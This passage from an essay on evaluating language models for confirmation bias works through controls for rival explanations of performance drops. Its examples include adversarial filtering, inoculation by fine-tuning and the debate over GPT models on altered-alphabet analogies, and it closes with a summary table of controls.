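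A more direct approach is to give the agent a problem where the obvious hypothesis is false and the evaluator knows which available tests would expose it. If the agent runs one of those tests and drops the hypothesis, it has looked for contrary evidence and used it. If it runs only tests that the false hypothesis would pass, the high probability it finally assigns to that hypothesis reflects weak testing. The validation check also needs examining, because an agent could protect a favoured hypothesis by rejecting contrary evidence more often than confirming evidence. The protocol records rejected evidence, so an evaluator can count the rejections of each kind.

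## What a drop in performance shows

Most of these tests rest on the same argument, whether the evaluator edits the evidence, challenges an earlier answer or collects cases in which a cue misleads:

1. The model is less accurate on contrary cases than on ordinary ones.
2. Nothing else about the contrary cases explains the difference.
3. Therefore, the model gives contrary evidence too little weight.

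The first premise, that performance dropped, is a measurement. Most disagreements are about the second, that confirmation bias explains the drop, because contrary cases can differ from ordinary ones in several ways at once. An evaluator has to run a separate control for each rival explanation, which is an extra test whose result would be different if that explanation were right.

### Rival explanations for a drop

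Contrary cases are often harder for reasons unrelated to the cue. If a patient's symptoms suggest pneumonia but the X-ray doesn't, the patient may have an unusual illness, and doctors would do worse on such cases too. Evaluators can control for this with neutral cases, which are equally hard but contain no cue that favours one answer. To match the difficulty, an evaluator could show doctors the test results without the symptoms, then choose neutral cases that the doctors diagnose correctly as often as the contrary cases.

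The contrary evidence may also be too weak to change the answer. For example, a clear X-ray might lower the probability of pneumonia only from 0.9 to 0.6. If the test set consisted of such patients and they all turned out to have bronchitis, a perfect Bayesian would get every case wrong. The set should contain only cases where the correct answer is the most probable given all the evidence.

Wrong labels distort a model's score more on contrary cases than on ordinary ones. For example, a hospital might have 1,000 patients, 950 of whom have the diagnosis that their symptoms suggest, and mix up "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia" in 2% of their records. These mistakes would move 19 ordinary patients into the contrary group and one contrary patient out of it. The contrary group would then have 68 patients, 28% of them with the wrong label. A model that diagnosed everyone correctly would seem to score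 99.9% on ordinary cases and 72% on contrary ones.

Other labels are open to dispute. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, give the example of whether "Ed ate a burrito" entails "Ed ate a sandwich". Most American English speakers would probably say it doesn't, but some regulators have argued that it does. Bowman and Dahl also cite a finding that 20% of examples across several inference datasets are significantly ambiguous. To audit the labels, an evaluator can have new annotators judge the cases without seeing the original labels, then score the model on the cases where the annotators agree separately from the rest.

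An unfamiliar format can lower a score by itself. Zhang and Li's null edits control for this, as do Verma and Agarwal's random words.

Performance may also drop because the model lacks a skill that only the contrary cases require. A model that can't read X-rays will do well when the symptoms point to the right diagnosis and badly when they don't, just like a model that reads the X-ray but dismisses it. Giving the model X-rays without symptoms tests the skill alone, but a model that passes this test may still be unable to use the skill within a longer problem.

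An evaluator needs to test in both directions to detect response bias. Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4 on 18 problems that asked which of two stories was the better analogy to a third. It got all 18 right when the correct story came first, but only 13 when it came second. People scored 78% in either order. If a confirmation-bias test put the correct story second in all its contrary cases, a preference for the first story would look like neglect of evidence.

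Discounting contrary evidence may be reasonable if its source is unreliable, so the test should state how reliable the source is, as Kumaran and colleagues did for the adviser in their experiment.

Finally, the drop may be due to chance. *(Ir)rationality and cognitive biases in large language models* gave seven models reasoning tasks from psychology and ran each task ten times because the answers varied. Repeat runs show how much a model's answers vary on the same cases, but they can't make up for having too few cases.

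### An example with numbers

Suppose an evaluator asks a model to choose among four diagnoses for three separate sets of 200 patients, with these invented results:

| Set | Correct answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cases | 190 | 95% |
| Equally hard neutral cases | 140 | 70% |
| Contrary cases | 120 | 60% |

Accuracy is 35 points lower on contrary cases than on ordinary ones. It is also 25 points lower on neutral cases, which contain no misleading cue, so only 10 points of the drop are specific to contrary evidence.

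Even those 10 points are uncertain. If p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies and each set has n cases, then

standard error of the difference = √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n)

Here the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3/200 + 0.6 × 0.4/200), or about 0.047. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so it runs from about 1 to 19 points. The true effect could be trivial or more than half of the original drop. Narrowing the interval to 5 points on either side would take about 700 cases in each set.

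The interval is also valid only if the neutral cases are as hard as the contrary ones. If the neutral cases are 5 points easier, that difference accounts for half of the apparent effect. Making each neutral case by removing only the cue from a contrary one gives a closer match than choosing different patients.

### Which wrong answers the model chooses

The model's wrong answers can be better evidence of bias than its accuracy. The model got 80 contrary cases wrong, and its favoured answer, "pneumonia", was one of three wrong options in each. A model that picked among the wrong options at random would choose pneumonia in about 27 of the 80 cases, with a standard deviation of about 4. If this model chose it in 62, that would be strong evidence of bias. If it chose it in 27, the cases would seem to be hard for some other reason, however much accuracy fell.

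An even spread is only a rough baseline, because pneumonia might be the most common mistake on these X-rays regardless of the symptoms. The evaluator can check by removing the symptoms and running the model again. Suppose it then makes 60 errors, 30 of which are "pneumonia". At that rate, about 40 of the original 80 errors would have been "pneumonia" even without the symptoms. The other 22 "pneumonia" errors suggest that the symptoms influenced the model.

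This method needs at least three answer options. With only two, every wrong answer on a contrary case is the favoured answer, so the direction of the errors adds no information.

### Test sets made from a model's mistakes

Evaluators often build adversarial test sets by keeping the cases that a model gets wrong. Suppose a model answers 1,000 cases and errs on a random 10% of them, which would differ in another run. If the evaluator keeps only the 100 cases it got wrong, its initial score on them is zero, but it will get about 90 right if it answers them again. A real model's errors are more consistent between runs than this, but rerunning the model is an easy way to find out how many of them were due to chance.

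Stable errors cause a different problem. Suppose two models are both 90% accurate but make unrelated mistakes. On a test set made from the first model's mistakes, the first model scores zero and the second about 90%. A set made from the second model's mistakes reverses the result. Bowman and Dahl point out that someone could build a benchmark entirely from the errors of any imperfect model. They also warn that developers could top such a benchmark with a model that makes different errors from the original model, but just as many.

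Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) measured these effects with 18 language models in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. They used a filtering method called AFLite, which trains many simple classifiers on the internal representations that one model, the adversary, produces for each example. AFLite then removes the examples that most of the classifiers get right, and repeats both steps until few easy examples remain.

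Most of the 18 models scored 80 to 90% on the full set of MNLI examples. On the examples left after filtering with the strongest adversary, none scored above 45%, and guessing would give about 33%. The ranking of the models also changed with the adversary used for filtering. This may be partly noise, because a few answers can move a model several places when all the scores lie between 35% and 45%.

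Noise doesn't explain why the model used to filter the examples did disproportionately badly on them. When Phang and colleagues tested each pretrained model on examples filtered with that same model, almost every model fell several places in the ranking, and none rose. They saw signs of the same effect in ANLI, an inference dataset in which people wrote examples to fool a particular model. RoBERTa-Large, the target in the second and third rounds, scored well below chance on the examples from those rounds, while most other models scored near chance.

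A score below chance is usually a sign that a cue is misleading the model, as with BERT on HANS. But selecting cases because a model gets them wrong can also push that model's score below chance, so those cases are not a good test of whether it is biased. Phang and colleagues recommend testing a wide range of models and not using the score of the adversary, the model used to select the cases, to measure how difficult a dataset is.

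Five people had labelled each of the original examples. The stronger the adversary used to filter them, the less these people agreed on the examples that remained. Some of these may be difficult but clear, and others ambiguous or mislabelled, but Phang and colleagues couldn't tell how many were of each kind. If a model fails on them, a developer could easily mistake a reasonable difference of opinion for the model ignoring evidence.

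### Retraining on a few of the hard cases

Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, suggest a way to find out why a model fails on difficult examples. They train it further on a small number of these examples, then test it on new ones and on the original test set. If it now does well on both, they conclude that its original training data lacked variety. If neither score changes, the model probably has a more basic limitation. If its score on the original test set falls, the two datasets may conflict, for example because one contains a shortcut that the other doesn't.

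They found all three outcomes among challenge sets for older inference models. One set added "and false is not true" to the end of each hypothesis, because models tended to treat negative words as a sign of contradiction. Further training a model called ESIM on 100 of these examples, less than 0.03% of the size of the original training set, closed over 90% of the gap, and the model stayed accurate on ordinary examples. But extra training closed little of the gap for misspelled words, even for a version of ESIM that could read individual characters.

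The original model may have had confirmation bias even if retraining closes the gap. Liu and colleagues conclude from this outcome that the challenge exposed no weakness in that family of models, but the original model did follow the cue. The quick recovery suggests that it could use the contrary evidence but hadn't learned to. If retraining makes no difference, it becomes more likely that the model lacks the skill to read the evidence, which wouldn't be confirmation bias.

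A model can also recover its accuracy without learning the skill being tested. A set of examples about quantities seemed to require arithmetic, yet ESIM closed the whole gap after training on 100 examples, while its accuracy on the original set fell substantially. Liu and colleagues found that three simple rules could score above 80% on the quantity set. For instance, 35% of the hypotheses contained "more than" or "less than", and 95% of those were labeled "neutral". The model probably learned rules like these instead of arithmetic.

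The distracting sentences that Jia and Liang added to Wikipedia paragraphs had a similar weakness. After training on 400 examples, a question-answering system called BiDAF recovered more than 60% of its lost performance on them, but did 7% worse on ordinary paragraphs. The distractor was always the last sentence, so the system had probably learned to ignore last sentences.

Later work used the method to test whether models use the right evidence in tables. *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) reports that training on altered tables improved a model's answers about other altered tables but worsened its answers about the original ones. A model that had learned to use the evidence in the tables should have done well on both.

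### A dispute over altered alphabets

Researchers have argued over several of these explanations in the case of letter-string analogies, puzzles that Douglas Hofstadter proposed for studying how people think. For example, if "a b c d" becomes "a b c e", most people say that "i j k l" should become "i j k m". In 2023, the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 did better than the average of 57 undergraduates on most types of these puzzles.

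GPT-3 might have been relying on its familiarity with the alphabet. Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning*, tested this by reordering 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters, or replacing the letters with symbols. The prompt always included the new alphabet. They borrowed the approach from *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), which gave language models unusual versions of familiar tasks, such as arithmetic in base 9. That paper's premise is that a model with a general method should do about as well on both versions.

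Suppose a problem prints an alphabet with "e" and "m" swapped, so that "l" comes just before "e". If "f g h i" becomes "f g h j", then "i j k l" should become "i j k e". The ordinary alphabet is the cue, which suggests "i j k m", and the printed alphabet is the contrary evidence.

People did about equally well on every alphabet, while the accuracy of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 dropped sharply on the altered ones. Averaged over all the alphabets, people scored 75%, GPT-3 49%, GPT-4 45% and GPT-3.5 35%. Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models lacked the generality of human reasoning by analogy.

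They had also tested the necessary skill separately, by asking which letter came before or after a given one. GPT-4 got at least 93% of these questions right on every kind of alphabet. In alphabets with two letters moved, GPT-3.5 could name the preceding letter only 49% of the time when either letter in the pair had been moved, so a missing skill may explain part of its drop.

In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied that the difficulty was counting. In their view, a model has to convert each letter to its position in the new alphabet, and language models are bad at counting items in a list. They tested a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code, which it typically used to look up the positions of letters. On a shuffled alphabet, this version did about as well as people, while GPT-4 without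 code did much worse.

Performing "as well as people" here means solving 70 of 120 problems. GPT-4 with code failed all 20 problems that involved repairing a sequence with one letter out of place, though 16 of its answers followed a different rule that also fitted the example. Webb and colleagues then tried a new alphabet, which is a good control for the possibility that GPT-4 had seen the published problems in training, and the results were nearly identical.

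The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of counting, however, because the two conditions differed in more than code. Without code, GPT-4 was prompted to give only the answer and no explanation, but with code it could reason at length. Reasoning alone may have helped, as it did for Qwen3-32B on DERELAB. A third condition, with reasoning but no code, would separate the effects of reasoning and code. The best evidence for Webb and colleagues' account comes from a very small sample, ten problems that involved skipping a letter. GPT-4 got nine of them wrong when it didn't use code to measure the gap between letters, and got the tenth right when it did.

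In their later paper, Lewis and Mitchell reject the counting explanation. To solve the puzzle, a solver needs to know which letter follows "l" in the printed alphabet but doesn't need to work out that "l" is the twelfth letter. GPT-4's success on the next-letter questions supports their view, at least for problems with steps of one letter.

They also report a drop that seems to have little to do with counting letters. Their number puzzles showed a grid of digits with one blank to fill in. GPT-4 scored 81% when the blank was in the bottom-right corner and 48% when it could be anywhere, while people scored 72% and 77%. Replacing the digits with symbols made almost no difference. GPT-4 could also identify the blank's position. The position of a blank isn't evidence against any answer, so this drop shows sensitivity to format and doesn't bear directly on confirmation bias.

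I think the code experiment weakens the claim that GPT-4 couldn't reason about a new alphabet, but it doesn't establish that counting was the obstacle. Neither side reports how often the models gave the answer that the ordinary alphabet would require, which is the figure that matters most for confirmation bias. Lewis and Mitchell sorted a sample of wrong answers into four categories, such as answers that followed an alternative rule, but none of the categories separates "i j k m" from other mistakes.

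Later work gives each side some support. *Can Large Language Models generalize analogy solving like children can?* (2024) found that children and adults easily transferred their knowledge to unfamiliar kinds of symbols, while the language models it tested did not. The review *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025) interprets the altered-alphabet results as a problem with retrieving and abstracting the relevant relations. On the other side, *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) lists counting the characters in a word among the tasks that advanced models still had trouble with. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) cites research that found that explicit reasoning reliably improves letter counting, while larger models and further training do not. If so, letting GPT-4 reason could have fixed its counting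 even without code.

Some of the difficulty may not depend on the altered alphabet. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) tested two small models on letter strings in the ordinary alphabet. After two examples, both largely solved problems that required moving the last letter forward. Moving the first letter back was harder, and one of the models, Gemma, got that letter right only 23.6% of the time.

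Lewis and Mitchell narrowed the title of their later paper to *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in GPT Models* (2025) when they published it in a journal. The narrower claim is easier to defend because they tested only GPT models and didn't let the models reason step by step. *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026) still cites the results for GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but those results are a poor guide to current reasoning models.

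### Why a model can pass and still be biased

A model may score as well on contrary cases as on neutral ones because its training data included some of the contrary cases. In the invented example, the model scored 60% on contrary cases and 70% on neutral ones. If it had memorized the answers to 30% of the contrary cases during training, its score on contrary cases would have been 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6, or 72%, which would have hidden the whole 10-point drop. New cases are the best protection, provided that the evaluator also keeps them out of public datasets.

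Training on the format can have the same result even if no test items leak. A system that learned to ignore the last sentence would pass a test in which every distractor comes last, but a distractor at the beginning could still mislead it. Varying the position and wording of the contrary evidence would expose this. The evaluator should also check whether a few simple rules are enough to pass the test, as they were with the quantity problems.

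A test is also limited by the cases it covers. A test made only of clear X-rays provides no evidence about how a model treats a normal blood test. Adversarial filtering can narrow coverage further because, as Bowman and Dahl note, it removes examples of anything the adversary already does well. A different model could do those things badly and still pass.

A test can also be too hard to show a drop, because a model that rarely solves the ordinary version has little room to do worse on the contrary one. On Lewis and Mitchell's most complex letter puzzles, people averaged 26% and GPT-4 about 20%, and accuracy changed little from one alphabet to another.

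Small samples can also hide a real drop. With 200 neutral and 200 contrary cases, an evaluator could measure no difference even if the true drop were 9 points. Detecting differences gets harder as models improve. Bowman and Dahl estimate that a few thousand examples are enough to detect an improvement from 80% to 81%, but that detecting one from 98% to 98.1% takes about a hundred times as many.

### Whether the tests measure one thing

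Even a reliable drop that persists under every control may not measure what the evaluator calls confirmation bias. A test has construct validity if it measures what it is supposed to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean et al., 2025) breaks this into several questions about language-model benchmarks, including whether a test covers all the important parts of the phenomenon, and whether its results agree with those of other tests of the same phenomenon and only those.

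According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), Bean and colleagues examined 445 benchmark papers published between 2018 and 2024. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 27% of the benchmarks relied at least partly on convenience sampling (using whatever examples were easy to get). These figures cover benchmarks in general, so they don't show how common the problems are in tests of confirmation bias. They suggest, however, that a published 10-point difference may come without an interval like the one calculated above.

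*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) attributes agreement between tests to a shared signal. If several benchmarks all measure mathematical reasoning, their scores should rise and fall together across models. By the same logic, after controlling for general ability, a model with a large BiasGap should tend to have low evidence-grounded accuracy and choose one-sided tests in Wason's game.

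The results so far don't fit this pattern well. Extended thinking nearly eliminated Qwen3-32B's BiasGap, but it made the model's tests in the number game more one-sided, as measured by Wason's ratio. Even within DERELAB, GPT-5-mini's performance after contrary evidence was poor on default reasoning and almost perfect on inheritance.

One possible reason is that some of the measures are flawed, and Wason's ratio certainly has problems. Another is that weighing evidence and searching for it are separate abilities, so a model could be good at one and bad at the other. Until researchers run several of these tests on the same models, it is safer to report that a model kept its answer after seeing contrary X-rays than to report that it has confirmation bias.

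### Controls and the results that would indicate bias

| Rival explanation | Control | Result that would indicate bias |
|---|---|---|
| The contrary cases are harder | Neutral cases of equal difficulty | Accuracy is lower on contrary cases than on neutral ones |
| The contrary evidence is too weak | Only cases that the full evidence settles | The drop remains |
| Labels are wrong or disputed | New annotators, who don't see the original labels | The drop remains on cases where they agree |
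| The format is unfamiliar | Null edits | Null edits change little, but contrary cases still cause errors |
| The model lacks a skill | The contrary evidence alone, without the cue | The model reads the evidence correctly alone but not alongside the cue |
| The model prefers one reply | Both answers as the favoured one, in both orders and wordings | The model keeps its favoured answer whichever reply expresses it |
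| The model has reason to distrust the source | A stated level of reliability | The model moves less than that reliability requires |
| The drop is due to chance | Repeat runs and more separate cases | The 95% interval for the drop excludes zero |
| The evaluator selected the model's own errors | Cases chosen without using that model | The drop remains |
| The model is making ordinary mistakes | A count of each wrong option, with and without the cue | The cue moves errors towards the favoured answer |
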